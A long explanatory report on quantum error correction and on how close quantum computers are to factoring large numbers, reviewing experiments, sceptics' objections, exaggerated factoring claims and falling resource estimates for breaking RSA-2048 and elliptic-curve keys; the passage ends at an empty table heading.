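Haroche and Raimond knew about the first error-correcting codes, which they called "watchdog" strategies. They expected these to become "exceedingly difficult" beyond a few gates unless someone discovered new physics, because the correction would itself rely on imperfect operations. Christopher Monroe and David Wineland, whose laboratory had built the ion-trap gate, objected in a letter that *Physics Today* printed in November as *Future of Quantum Computing Proves to Be Debatable*. They called the difficulties "technical, not fundamental". Haroche and Raimond replied that the probability of decoherence grows exponentially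 with the size of the system. They added that time would settle the dispute, "although it may take a decade", but it took almost three decades.

### How a code can outrun the noise

The simplest classical code stores a bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each copy fails 1 percent of the time, the vote fails only about 0.03 percent of the time, because at least two copies have to fail together. Even this simple code has a threshold, because voting reduces errors only when each copy fails less than 50 percent of the time. If each copy fails 60 percent of the time, voting makes errors more likely.

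Quantum error correction is possible despite two facts that seem to rule it out. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit to check for an error destroys the state it holds. The codes that Shor and others devised spread the state across a group of entangled qubits and measure only comparisons between them, such as whether two neighbours agree. These comparisons locate an error without revealing anything about the stored state.

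Error correction also answers Landauer's objection that quantum computers lack clean values, because measurement turns an error of any size into an all-or-nothing error. Suppose a badly timed pulse leaves a qubit with an amplitude of 0.1 for having flipped. In 99 cases out of 100, comparing it with the other qubits in the code shows no flip, and the measurement itself restores the qubit to its correct state. In the remaining case, the comparison shows a complete flip, which the machine can undo.

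Haroche and Raimond's point about the imperfect watchdog still applies, because the comparisons use gates that can also fail. Several groups addressed it in the late 1990s by proving the threshold theorem, which guarantees that a computation of any length can succeed if the gates' error rate is below a threshold and the failures are local and only weakly correlated. Sceptics later made the correlation condition their main target.

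Preskill gives a short argument for why the surface code, the code experimenters have used most, has a threshold. The code arranges qubits in a square grid and compares only neighbours. A few scattered errors cause mismatches that a classical program called a decoder can use to find and fix them. The stored state is lost only if errors and mistaken repairs form an unbroken chain from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge. With each added link, the number of possible chains roughly triples, while the probability of any particular chain shrinks. Below a certain error rate, the probability shrinks fast enough to outweigh the growing number of chains, so a wider grid protects the state better, but above that rate a wider grid makes losing it more likely.

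Preskill's deliberately crude estimate guarantees a threshold of at least 2.8 percent, but it leaves out faults in the comparisons. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) includes these faults in simulations and finds a threshold of 0.7 to 0.8 percent.

### The price of one good qubit

A rule of thumb for the surface code shows what reliability costs:

p_L ≈ 0.1 × (p / p_th)^((d + 1) / 2)

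Here p_L is the probability that the logical qubit suffers an error in one cycle of comparisons, p is the physical error rate, and p_th is the threshold. The code distance d is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can corrupt the logical qubit without any comparison detecting them, and it equals the width of the grid. The exponent, just over half of d, is the number of errors needed to make the decoder fail. A grid of distance d has d² qubits holding the data and d² − 1 making the comparisons, so one logical qubit needs 2d² − 1 physical ones.

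Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and the target is one logical error in a trillion cycles (10^-12), about what the largest computations in chemistry and cryptography require. With a physical error rate of 0.1 percent, p / p_th is one tenth, so each increase of 1 in the exponent cuts the logical error rate by a factor of ten. The exponent has to be 11, which means a distance of 21 and 881 physical qubits per logical qubit. With a physical error rate of 0.5 percent, each increase only halves the logical error rate, so the exponent has to be 37, which means a distance of 73 and about 10,700 physical qubits per logical qubit.

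| Physical error rate | Error reduction each time d grows by 2 | Distance for 10^-12 | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 times | 11 | 241 |
| 0.1% | 10 times | 21 | 881 |
| 0.5% | 2 times | 73 | 10,657 |
| 1% or more | None | No distance is enough | None is enough |

IBM's 1,121-qubit Condor chip could therefore have held one such logical qubit at best, even if its gates had failed only once in a thousand operations. A program that uses a thousand logical qubits would need 881,000 physical qubits at that error rate and more than ten million at 0.5 percent. Estimates of how many qubits it would take to break RSA-2048 depend on this kind of arithmetic.

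A chip that has only just passed the threshold is still very far from useful, and near the threshold the rule's predictions are very sensitive to the threshold's exact value. In the simulations in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack*, at a physical error rate of 0.5 percent, going from distance 3 to distance 17 cut errors by a factor of only about 15. The rule predicts a factor of 128 with a threshold of 1 percent, but 17 with a threshold of 0.75 percent. If the lower threshold is right, the example in the third row of the table would need a distance of 125 and about 31,000 physical qubits.

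Better codes need fewer physical qubits. Bravyi and Cross (2023), in *High-threshold and low-overhead fault-tolerant quantum memory*, described an IBM code with an error threshold of 0.8 percent. They calculated that, at a physical error rate of 0.1 percent, 288 physical qubits could preserve 12 logical qubits for nearly a million cycles, and estimated that the surface code would need nearly 3,000 to do the same. These figures cover only storage, and computing on the stored qubits would require additional resources.

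### What Willow showed

When Google announced its Willow chip in December 2024, its error-correction result mattered more than the speed benchmark announced with the chip. Google Quantum AI had already reported that result in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). The team ran surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on a 105-qubit chip, and each step up in distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest code used 101 qubits, including four that remove a particular kind of fault, and failed in 0.143 percent of cycles. Its logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit.

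The experiment contradicts Haroche and Raimond on the point they considered decisive, because the larger system kept its information longer than the smaller one. Each cycle of the distance-7 code uses 168 two-qubit gates, and the chip ran more than 40,000 such gates during the logical qubit's average lifetime, whereas Haroche and Raimond had expected trouble after a few.

But Willow's logical qubit only stored a state, and storing it reliably enough for a long program would take many more physical qubits. An improvement of 2.14 per step means the chip's error rate was only about half the threshold. Google's team calculated that reaching one error in a million cycles would take a code distance of 27 and 1,457 physical qubits. Extending the same trend to one error in a trillion cycles gives a distance of 63 and nearly 8,000 physical qubits. Better qubits would help far more than extra ones,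 since halving the physical error rate would make the distance-27 logical qubit about 10,000 times more reliable.

The team also used a repetition code to look for errors that a larger code cannot remove. This code protects against only one type of error but reaches large distances with few qubits. In tests over 20 billion cycles, the error rate stopped falling at about 10^-10 as the code grew. Roughly once an hour, a burst of errors struck about 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and Google does not know the cause. An earlier chip had reached its limit at about 10^-6 because of bursts every ten seconds or so. The team attributes those to high-energy impacts and has largely stopped them by redesigning a circuit component. Better engineering may lower the new limit too, but that limit is currently a hundred times too high for the example above, and the surface-code arithmetic does not include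 it.

### Storing, computing and merely detecting

Since Willow, other groups have stored logical qubits on different hardware and seen errors fall as the code grew. Atom Computing did this with neutral atoms over repeated rounds of correction, according to Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026). Researchers at the University of Southern California and the company Quantum Elements did it on IBM chips whose wiring does not match the surface code, as the security writer Marin Ivezic describes in *Surface Code Scaling on IBM Heavy-Hex Heron Processors* (2026).

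The strongest storage result so far comes from Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine Helios. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used the colour code, a relative of the surface code on a honeycomb pattern. Their distance-7 code used 73 qubits and failed about five times in a million cycles, nearly 300 times less often than Willow's. Each step in distance cut errors about twelvefold. If that continued, an error rate of 10^-12 would require a distance of 21 and 661 physical qubits, compared with nearly 8,000 on Willow's trend. But the distance-7 figure is based on three failures in 29,000 runs, and nobody has tested whether the trend continues.

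Lavasani and colleagues also ran gates on pairs of logical qubits. At distance 5, a logical gate failed about 7 times in 100,000, compared with 95 for the same operations on unencoded physical qubits. At distance 3, encoding barely helped. These were all Clifford gates, which suit error correction but which an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. A full quantum computation also needs a non-Clifford gate, which in this design uses up specially prepared "magic states" and requires the decoder to keep up with the machine. The Quantinuum group has not yet shown magic states improving with distance. It decoded its results after the runs, although it found decoders that look fast enough.

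The main weakness of trapped-ion machines is their speed, which Ivezic (2026) singles out in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*. Quantinuum's fastest decoders took a few tenths of a millisecond per cycle and were about ten times faster than the machine, which implies that a cycle takes a few milliseconds. A cycle on Willow takes 1.1 microseconds. A billion cycles would take about 18 minutes on Willow and more than a month on Helios, so Helios would be much slower to finish a long program even though its qubits are better.

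Small programs now run on corrected qubits. Perlin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Execution of Error-Corrected Quantum Algorithms*, ran two complete algorithms on Quantinuum machines using only fault-tolerant components, with each logical qubit in a seven-qubit code that can correct one error. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Helix*, reports that Quantinuum has also stored logical qubits in a more compact code called Helix, run gates on them and entangled them with qubits in another code. DeBry, Valdes Martinez and Plocki (2026), in *Error-tolerant gate set for single-ion logical qubits*, encoded each logical qubit in the many internal states of a single ion. Their entangling gate flagged 99.97 percent of its errors. A flagged error has a known location, which makes it much easier to correct later, but correcting it would still require a larger code.

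Some announced "logical qubits" only detect errors and do not correct them. Infleqtion, a neutral-atom company, encoded 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that the code had distance 2. Such a code can detect a single error but cannot locate it, so the operator has to discard the run. Unruh ruled out this strategy in 1994. If each step has a 1 percent chance of triggering a discard, 37 percent of runs survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000. A count of logical qubits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the code's distance and what happened to the faulty runs. This also applies to the 70 logical qubits in a 15-minute IBM calculation that Rojas (2026) describes in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*.

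### Dyakonov: too many numbers to control

The threshold theorem did not persuade everyone. Mikhail Dyakonov, a theoretical physicist at Montpellier, concluded in *Quantum Computing: A View from the Enemy Camp* (2001) that nobody would build a working device in the foreseeable future. In *Prospects for quantum computing* (2014), he argued that a useful machine needs at least 1,000 qubits and must precisely control the roughly 10^300 continuous amplitudes that describe their state, far more than there are protons in the universe. Because nobody can set a continuous quantity exactly, he argued, every assumption behind the theorem holds only approximately, and theorists have never listed how good each approximation has to be. He therefore rejected the theorem as evidence that a physical machine can work. In *When will we have a quantum computer?* (2019), he compared the task to riding a bicycle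 with a thousand joints.

A thousand qubits do have about 10^300 amplitudes, but engineers do not have to control each one. They control pulses that act on one or two qubits at a time, and the number of pulses grows with the length of the program. A thousand tossed coins have just as many possible outcomes, each with its own probability, and nobody has to adjust those probabilities individually to toss the coins.

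Dyakonov's demand for a list of tolerances is fairer, and experiments have started to supply one. Google's team deliberately rotated all the qubits by the wrong amount, and larger codes kept outperforming smaller ones until about 20 percent of the comparisons showed errors, against about 8 percent in normal operation. This kind of imprecision therefore has a tolerance, and Willow was within it. In *Logical Gate Set Tomography* (2026), researchers examined the errors that survive correction on a smaller Quantinuum machine and found mostly random ones, with weak possible signs of the steady misrotations that worried Landauer. Many more runs on the company's detailed simulator gave strong evidence that such misrotations do occur, so researchers will need to watch for them as codes grow.

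He also pointed out that qubits with slightly different energies rotate on their own between gates, and that an engineer who can't read the amplitudes has no way to find a fault. Both problems turned up on Helios. In the early runs certain comparisons failed too often, which led the team to find a mistake in how the control software tracked the qubits' rotation, without reading any amplitudes. They fixed the software, though the resulting errors had made no significant difference to the logical error rate because the code was already correcting them. Dyakonov also worried that the huge classical control apparatus would become unstable. This has not happened at present sizes. Google repeated its measurements over 15 hours and the error suppression held steady.

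He was clearly wrong in 2014 when he called the difficulties of going from 5 qubits to 50 "hardly surmountable", since Google had a working 53-qubit chip five years later. Theorists have only partly met his challenge to produce a complete recipe, testable on a personal computer, for storing one qubit 100 or 1,000 times longer than its decoherence time. Simulations of the surface code now come close, but they usually treat noise as random flips and leave out the small continuous imprecisions he cared about. In hardware, Google's Willow chip has extended storage time by a factor of 2.4. His broader claim, that control fails at thousands or millions of qubits, is untested because nobody has built an error-corrected machine of that size.

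### Kalai: errors that arrive together

The Israeli mathematician Gil Kalai accepts that the threshold theorem is mathematically correct but doubts that noise in nature is as weakly correlated as the theorem requires. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (Kalai, 2026) restates a conjecture he first made in 2006. A gate on two qubits has a small probability of scrambling both at once. Kalai conjectures that any two entangled physical qubits suffer the same joint scrambling at about the same rate, however they became entangled.

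A three-qubit example shows how Kalai's prediction differs from the standard view. An experimenter can entangle qubits 1 and 3 without bringing them together, by applying a gate to 1 and 2, another to 2 and 3, and then measuring 2. If each gate fails independently with probability t, faults affect both 1 and 3 only when both gates fail, which has probability t², or 0.0025 percent when t is 0.5 percent. Kalai predicts a probability near 0.5 percent, about 200 times as high.

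Kalai expects many or essentially all pairs of physical qubits in an error-correcting code to be entangled, in the sense that measuring the other qubits would leave the pair entangled. He proves that if every pair shares errors at a rate proportional to t, then a quarter or more of all the qubits must fail together with a probability of at least about 0.22t, however many qubits there are. Adding qubits would never remove such events, and the logical error rate would stop improving.

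Kalai argues that the physical processes that entangle qubits would also correlate the noise affecting them. This is his reply to the obvious objection that noise has no way of depending on whether qubits are entangled. Preskill proved in 2012 that an error threshold still exists under correlated noise if the interactions that affect many or distant qubits weaken fast enough, but Kalai doubts that they do. In 2015 Kalai and the mathematician Greg Kuperberg proved that error correction can succeed even against noise that spreads like a disease. Kuperberg thought this answered Kalai's doubts, while Kalai thought it only clarified what kind of noise would make error correction fail.

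The weakest part of Kalai's case is that he set out to "reverse engineer" noise that would defeat error correction, and offers no physical mechanism for it. He acknowledges that the conjecture alone was not a reason for others to change their minds. *The Role of Correlated Noise in Quantum Computing* (2011) reviewed his objections under the heading "more speculative", but described them as a useful way to understand noise better.

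Experiments give Kalai's conjecture a little support but mostly count against it. Correlated errors account for an estimated 17 percent of the error budget on one of Google's chips, and the hourly bursts are the kind of event that defeats a code. But the bursts came about once in three billion cycles, whereas the conjecture implies closer to once in several thousand. That comparison is imperfect because a repetition code involves little entanglement, and Helios allows a better one. If t there is about 0.05 percent, Kalai's bound implies that a quarter of the qubits would fail together about once in 10,000 cycles. Such failures should often defeat a distance-7 code, which is guaranteed to correct only three errors. The code failed about once in 200,000 cycles. This calculation is rough, since "comparable" leaves room for a smaller t and the bound assumes that all pairs behave alike, but an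 effect as strong as Kalai describes should probably have been seen by now.

Kalai made a separate argument, which doesn't depend on unusual noise, in *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019). He reasoned that ordinary noise makes the output of small uncorrected machines easy to imitate classically, and that good error correction requires even lower noise than beating a classical computer does. He predicted that near-term experiments would achieve neither quantum supremacy nor good-quality error-correcting codes. He still disputes claims that supremacy has been achieved. The Willow and Helios results contradict his prediction about codes if "good-quality" means operating below the threshold, though Kalai could set a higher bar.

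In 2026 Kalai argued, for example, that a distance-15 surface code with the low noise that fault tolerance requires may be physically unattainable. None of the surface-code or colour-code experiments described above went beyond distance 7, so they do not rule out this prediction. Existing machines could run the three-qubit test, and he has proposed using IBM's publicly accessible ones. A critic told him that few laboratories would spend time on something they consider so unlikely, and he agreed.

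## Factoring: from the number 15 to the keys that protect the internet

Factoring is the easiest task to follow from demonstration to use. Researchers have factored tiny numbers on quantum computers since 2001, and they have calculated in detail what kind of machine would break real encryption. Much of that encryption is RSA, in which every public key contains a large number that is the product of two primes the owner keeps secret. Anyone who recovers the primes can read the owner's messages. In RSA-2048, the large number has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits.

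### Finding factors by finding a period

Shor's algorithm finds factors indirectly, by looking for a repeating pattern. For 15, a person can find the pattern by hand. The calculation starts with a base that shares no factor with 15, such as 7, and takes the remainders when its successive powers are divided by 15. 7 leaves 7, 49 leaves 4, 343 leaves 13 and 2,401 leaves 1. The sequence 7, 4, 13, 1 then repeats, so its period is 4.

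Dividing 7⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 1, so 15 must divide 7⁴ − 1, which equals (49 − 1) × (49 + 1), or 48 × 50. Fifteen divides neither 48 nor 50, so one of its prime factors must divide 48 and the other 50. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5. An ordinary computer finds such divisors quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Some bases fail, for example because their period is odd, but at least half work, and trying another takes little extra work.

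The hard part is finding the period, which can be hundreds of digits long for a 2,048-bit number. No computer could list that many remainders to see where they repeat.

A quantum computer finds the period with two groups of qubits, a control register and a work register. It first puts the control register into an equal combination of all possible exponents, then computes each exponent's remainder in the work register. Exponents with the same remainder are a whole number of periods apart, and an operation called the quantum Fourier transform uses that regular spacing to cancel the unwanted outputs. Nearly all the amplitude ends up close to multiples of 2^n / r, where n is the number of control qubits and r is the period. With three control qubits and a period of 4, the only possible outputs are 0, 2, 4 and 6. These are 2 apart, and dividing 2^3 = 8 by 2 gives the period, 4.

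Nearly all of the machine's operations go into computing the remainders. To raise 7 to an unknown power, the machine multiplies by 7, 7², 7⁴ and so on, performing each multiplication only if a particular control qubit is 1. The demonstrations so far differ mainly in how many of these conditional multiplications the experimenters actually carried out.

### Fifteen, twenty-one and a tossed coin

In 2001, Vandersypen, Steffen and colleagues at IBM and Stanford factored 15, as reported in *Experimental realization of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm using nuclear magnetic resonance*. Their qubits were the nuclei of five fluorine and two carbon atoms in a molecule they had made for the experiment. The molecules were in a liquid at room temperature, and about 300 radio pulses drove the computation in under three-quarters of a second. The group found a period of 4 with base 7 and a period of 2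 with base 11, and both gave the factors 3 and 5. They wrote that their experiment did not imply that the method would scale.

They had also left out gates that would make no difference for this particular number. The complete algorithm would have needed 4,608 gates on 21 qubits to factor 15, according to *State of the art and prospects for quantum computing* (2012), a sceptical review. Every experiment up to then had used a shortened version, called a compiled circuit.

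The factoring of 21 dates from 2012 and used two particles of light. Martín-López, Laing and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental realisation of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm using qubit recycling*, chose base 4, whose powers leave the remainders 4, 16 and 1 when divided by 21. The period is therefore 3. Odd periods usually fail, but this one works because 4 is a square. Raising 4 to half the period, 1.5, gives 8, and the numbers on either side, 7 and 9, share the factors 7 and 3 with 21. The group saved qubits by reusing a single control qubit and giving the work register only three states, one for each remainder.

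The two output bits matched the theory closely, but two bits are too few to recover a period of 3, so the experiment did not complete the factorisation. Skosana and Tame (2021), in *Demonstration of Shor's factoring algorithm for N=21 on IBM quantum processors*, pointed this out and completed the factorisation with a third output bit, using five qubits of an IBM machine. Their first circuit had more than 40 two-qubit gates, and its output looked the same as random noise. The right pattern appeared only after they halved the number of gates.

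These results are flawed because the saving depends on already knowing the period. To build a work register with three states, the designer has to know that powers of 4 leave only three different remainders when divided by the number being factored, and that number of remainders is the period.

*Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer* (Smolin, Smith and Vargo, 2013) proved that every product of two different odd primes has a base with a period of 2, so two qubits are enough to factor such a number of any size. For 15, one such base is 4, because 4² is 16, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. But the paper's method for finding the base starts from the two primes, and anyone who has the base can work out the factors without a quantum computer. With 4 as the base, the factors of 15 are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 + 1 = 5.

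With a period of 2, a perfect machine outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, just as a coin toss does. Smolin and his co-authors therefore tossed coins to "factor" two numbers, the 768-bit RSA-768 and one of 20,000 bits, with 20 tosses for each. A 2012 experiment with superconducting qubits found the factors of 15 in 48 percent of its runs, while a coin would succeed in 50 percent. Smolin and his co-authors concluded that it is "not legitimate for a compiler to know the answer", and proposed judging experiments by the length of the period found instead of the size of the number. By that measure, the experiment that factored 21, which found a period of 3, was a step back from the 2001 work.

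They did accept the experiments as tests of technology, and 21 was a better choice than 15 for that purpose. Every period for 15 is 2 or 4, so a perfect output looks the same as a few random bits and can't show whether the cancellation worked. With a period of 3, the output is uneven. Martín-López and colleagues expected the result 00 three times as often as 10, and the difference nearly disappeared when they simulated decoherence from their data. Their experiment was evidence of quantum interference but not of factoring.

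Noise soon limited attempts to factor larger numbers with Shor's algorithm. *An Experimental Study of Shor's Factoring Algorithm on IBM Q* (2019) reports that results from compiled circuits on IBM hardware agreed well with theory for 15 and 21, but not for 35. Much larger factorizations were still announced. In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) collected these claims and explained the tricks behind them. In some cases, a classical computer had first turned the factoring problem into a much easier one. After such preprocessing, for example, the 13-digit number factored in 2019 needed only a three-qubit circuit.

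Other claims depended on the choice of number. If two primes are close together, their product lies just below a perfect square, and a method that goes back to the mathematician Pierre de Fermat finds them at once. Take the first square above the number and subtract the number from it. If what remains is also a square, the factors follow. For 143 the first square is 144, the remainder is 1, and the factors are 12 − 1 and 12 + 1. The same single step works for all four of these claims:

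| Year | Number | As a difference of squares | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 143 | 12² − 1² | 11 × 13 |
| 2014 | 56,153 | 237² − 4² | 233 × 241 |
| 2018 | 4,088,459 | 2,022² − 5² | 2,017 × 2,027 |
| 2019 | 1,099,551,473,989 | 1,048,595² − 6² | 1,048,589 × 1,048,601 |

A person with a pocket calculator could match any of these quantum factoring demonstrations. In 2024 researchers using a D-Wave machine claimed to have factored numbers as long as those in RSA-2048, but the two primes in each number differed by only 2 or 6. Software that makes real keys rejects primes that lie close together. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a program that factors each of the ten numbers in the D-Wave paper in about 16.5 seconds on a VIC-20, a home computer from 1981. Their paper is a satire, in which they also find a factor of 15 and 21 by having a dog bark three times, but its arithmetic is easy to check.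 They found no quantum factorisation that used neither specially built numbers nor heavy classical preparation.

A demonstration can also succeed by luck, without prior knowledge of the answer. The QDay Prize offered one bitcoin, then worth about $77,000, for breaking the largest possible key with Shor's algorithm on a present-day quantum computer. The contest used elliptic-curve keys, a common alternative to RSA that a variant of the algorithm also breaks. In April 2026 the organisers announced that the winner had broken a 15-bit key, 512 times larger than the key in the previous public demonstration. Yuval Adam, a programmer, replaced the quantum computer's output with random numbers and got equally good results.

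Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google's quantum laboratory who had declined to take part, explains the problem in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize* (2026). On small problems, the algorithm succeeds no matter how badly the hardware works, because its classical steps check each candidate answer and discard the wrong ones. A 15-bit key has only about 32,000 possible values, so random candidates soon include the right one. The winner's circuit was correct, but nobody had checked whether the method would also work without any contribution from the quantum computer. Gidney wrote that the entry would have produced the same result in 1996, when quantum computers barely existed. The organisers accepted the criticism a day after he published it.

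### Why nobody has properly factored 21

Quantum computers have improved since 2001 in ways this record does not show, because factoring 21 is much harder than factoring 15. Gidney's *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (2025) compares the circuit from 2001 with the best circuit he could find for 21 that performs all the multiplications. The circuit for 15 has 21 entangling gates, the two-qubit operations that cause most errors, and the one for 21 has 2,405, about 115 times as many. People he asks to guess the ratio tend to say that factoring 21 takes a quarter more gates than factoring 15, or perhaps twice as many.

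The difference comes from coincidences in the number 15. With base 2, the algorithm multiplies in turn by 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The six multiplications by 1 require no gates. The first multiplication requires almost none, whatever number is being factored, because it always starts from 1. That leaves the multiplication by 4. Because 15 is one less than a power of two, multiplying by 4 only rotates the binary digits, which takes two conditional swaps.

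For 21, the ten multipliers are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, and none of them is 1. The free first step saves a tenth of the work instead of half. Multiplying by 4 can no longer be done by just moving digits, and the best known circuit for it uses 41 Toffoli gates, which are three-qubit operations that each break down into six entangling gates. Gidney estimates that these three differences make the circuit about 4, 1.8 and 20 times larger, respectively. He and his colleagues also used computationally intensive searches to shrink the circuit for 21, and he thinks that with a normal amount of optimisation it would be about 500 times as large as the one for 15.

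At one error in a thousand gates, about 98 percent of runs of the circuit for 15 would finish without an error, compared with 9 percent for 21. At five errors in a thousand, only about six runs in a million would succeed for 21. An honest factorisation of 21 is therefore at the edge of what the best uncorrected hardware could do. Gidney expects it to require error correction, which could multiply the number of qubits needed by another hundred. He estimates that typical gate error rates have fallen from around 10 percent in 1996 to around 0.1 percent. That hundredfold improvement is about as large as the increase in difficulty from factoring 15 to factoring 21, so hardware could improve that much without changing the factoring record.

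Extrapolating from the record gives absurd answers. *Extrapolating quantum factoring* (2025), a blog post, takes the two results at face value and calculates that, because the largest factored number grew by about half a bit in a decade, a quantum computer would not break a 1,024-bit key for 20,000 years. This assumes that each further bit is equally hard to add. But 15 was unusually easy to factor, and beyond 21 the gate count grows roughly with the cube of the number of bits, so doubling the length of a number multiplies the gates by about eight.

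Error correction makes the later steps even easier, because the logical error rate falls exponentially as the code grows, while the length of the program grows only as the cube of the number's length in bits. The full algorithm for a 2,048-bit number has about 70 million times as many gates as the one for 21. If physical gates fail once in a thousand operations, the surface code would have to be widened by two qubits about eight times to make logical qubits reliable enough for the longer program. That program also needs far more logical qubits, and so a much bigger machine. Still, a laboratory that could factor 21 with properly corrected qubits would have solved much of the problem, and the record could stay flat for years and then rise quickly.

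Several groups have looked for a better way to measure progress. In *Brace for impact*, Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo (2025) published a series of elliptic-curve problems, from 6 to 256 bits, so that outsiders can see how large a problem each machine can solve. They cautioned that the series gives imperfect warning, because teams may not publish and progress may come abruptly. The QDay Prize also shows that results on the smallest problems need to be compared with random guessing. Gidney advises tracking error correction, such as whether larger codes keep becoming more reliable.

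### The falling price of RSA-2048

While the demonstrations stalled, theorists kept lowering their estimates of what a code-breaking machine would need. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) compare the estimates published since 2010 by multiplying the number of physical qubits by the running time. The first estimates for the surface code were about ten billion qubit-days, or a billion qubits running for ten days. Their own estimate, from October 2026, is about 70,000 qubit-days. They attribute such reductions to better algorithms, better error correction and better hardware. The first two require no laboratory work, but someone still has to build any better hardware that an estimate assumes.

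In 2019, Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million noisy qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in eight hours. In May 2025, Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* reduced the requirement to under a million qubits, with a longer run time of under a week. The two estimates can be compared directly because they make the same hardware assumptions: the qubits sit on a square grid and interact only with their neighbours, one gate in a thousand fails, a cycle of error correction takes a microsecond, and the control system reacts within ten microseconds.

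Much of the saving came from a new way to do the arithmetic. The older design stored the running product as a full 2,048-bit number and needed about 6,200 logical qubits in all. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to avoid storing the full number. The machine computes the remainder when the product is divided by one small prime at a time, each about 22 bits long. It adds a contribution from each remainder to a running total and keeps only the total's leading digits. The result is slightly wrong and repeats only approximately, but the period can still be found.

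Their method needed only about half as many logical qubits as the key has bits, but it took two trillion Toffoli gates instead of three billion. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive in an error-corrected machine because they use up magic states. Gidney cut the number of Toffoli gates more than a hundredfold, using about 1,400 logical qubits. He also packed idle logical qubits into denser codes and prepared magic states in a way that takes fewer resources.

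Part of this gain came from running a smaller machine for longer. The older design needs 20 million qubits for eight hours, or 6.7 million qubit-days. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025), a review, gives the newer design's running time as roughly five days, which with 900,000 qubits makes 4.5 million qubit-days. The number of qubit-days fell by about a third, while the number of qubits fell 22-fold. The number of qubits matters more for when such a machine might exist, since engineers find it easier to run a machine for longer than to build one twenty times the size, though the machine then has to stay reliable for days.

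The new arithmetic narrowed the gap far more than larger chips did. In 2019 the requirement was about 380,000 times the number of qubits on Google's 53-qubit chip. In 2025 it was about 8,600 times the number on the 105-qubit Willow. The gap shrank by a factor of 44, and the larger chip accounted for only a factor of two. This comparison counts only qubits, so it leaves out Willow's progress in error correction.

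### Smaller machines with harder parts

The estimates from 2026 are smaller again, but most of them assume different hardware. The Pinnacle design, which replaces the surface code with denser codes, is estimated to need fewer than 100,000 physical qubits to break RSA-2048. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), from a group at Caltech and the start-up Oratomic, gives an even lower estimate. Dense codes protect many logical qubits in one block, but they require comparisons between qubits that are far apart, which means long wires on a chip. Atoms held by lasers suit these codes better because the machine can move them next to each other during the computation.

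Atom-based machines are slow, however. If a machine took a millisecond per cycle instead of a microsecond and performed Gidney's steps in the same order, his five days would become nearly 14 years. Designers can shorten this by running more steps at once, which takes more atoms. This may be partly why another estimate for atoms, *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), published only two months later, describes a machine 50 times larger. A qubit count is therefore of little use without a running time, even for a single type of hardware.

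The smallest detailed estimate for a superconducting machine, by Pappalardo and colleagues, is 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. It uses cat qubits, and most of the team works at Alice & Bob, a French company that builds them. Qubits have two types of error: bit flips, which exchange 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the sign between the two amplitudes. A cat qubit stores its state in an oscillating electromagnetic field. Adding energy to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer and phase flips only moderately more common. If bit flips are rare enough to ignore, the error-correcting code has to correct only phase flips and can be much smaller.

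For RSA-2048, "rare enough" means about one bit flip per qubit per century. The computation takes about ten runs of nearly eight hours each. During one run, 22,593 qubits accumulate about 20 qubit-years of operation, so a bit-flip time of 100 years gives about a one-in-five chance of a flip somewhere. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that this bit-flip time is far longer than any that laboratories have measured. They calculate that with a bit-flip time of one hour, an extra layer of error correction would raise the total to about 45,000 qubits. That number is more useful than the one in their title, and it is still 20 times lower than Gidney's.

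Ivezic (2026), in *Alice & Bob*, a commentary published when the estimate came out, promised to explain what the headlines would get wrong. A week later, Farkas (2026) published *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*, a headline that included the three days but left out the hundred years.

In March 2026, Google estimated what it would take to break elliptic-curve keys, which protect web traffic, messaging and most cryptocurrencies. These keys, typically 256 bits, are much shorter than RSA keys because the best classical attack on them is slower. Shor's algorithm isn't slowed in the same way, so the shorter keys are easier for it to break. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, calculate that a superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break such a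 key in minutes. They assume a flat chip and one error per thousand gates, much as Gidney does, so the nearly 20-fold reduction from earlier estimates comes from better algorithms, not more optimistic hardware assumptions. The circuit needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates.

They withheld the circuit itself, saying it would help attackers, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets others verify a claim without seeing the details behind it. The first version of the proof software had a bug that undermined this guarantee, and they corrected it in April. In June, independent researchers gave the claim better support by openly publishing a construction with comparable resource requirements, as Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*. An open contest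 then improved the central step further, partly with help from AI.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Main hardware assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
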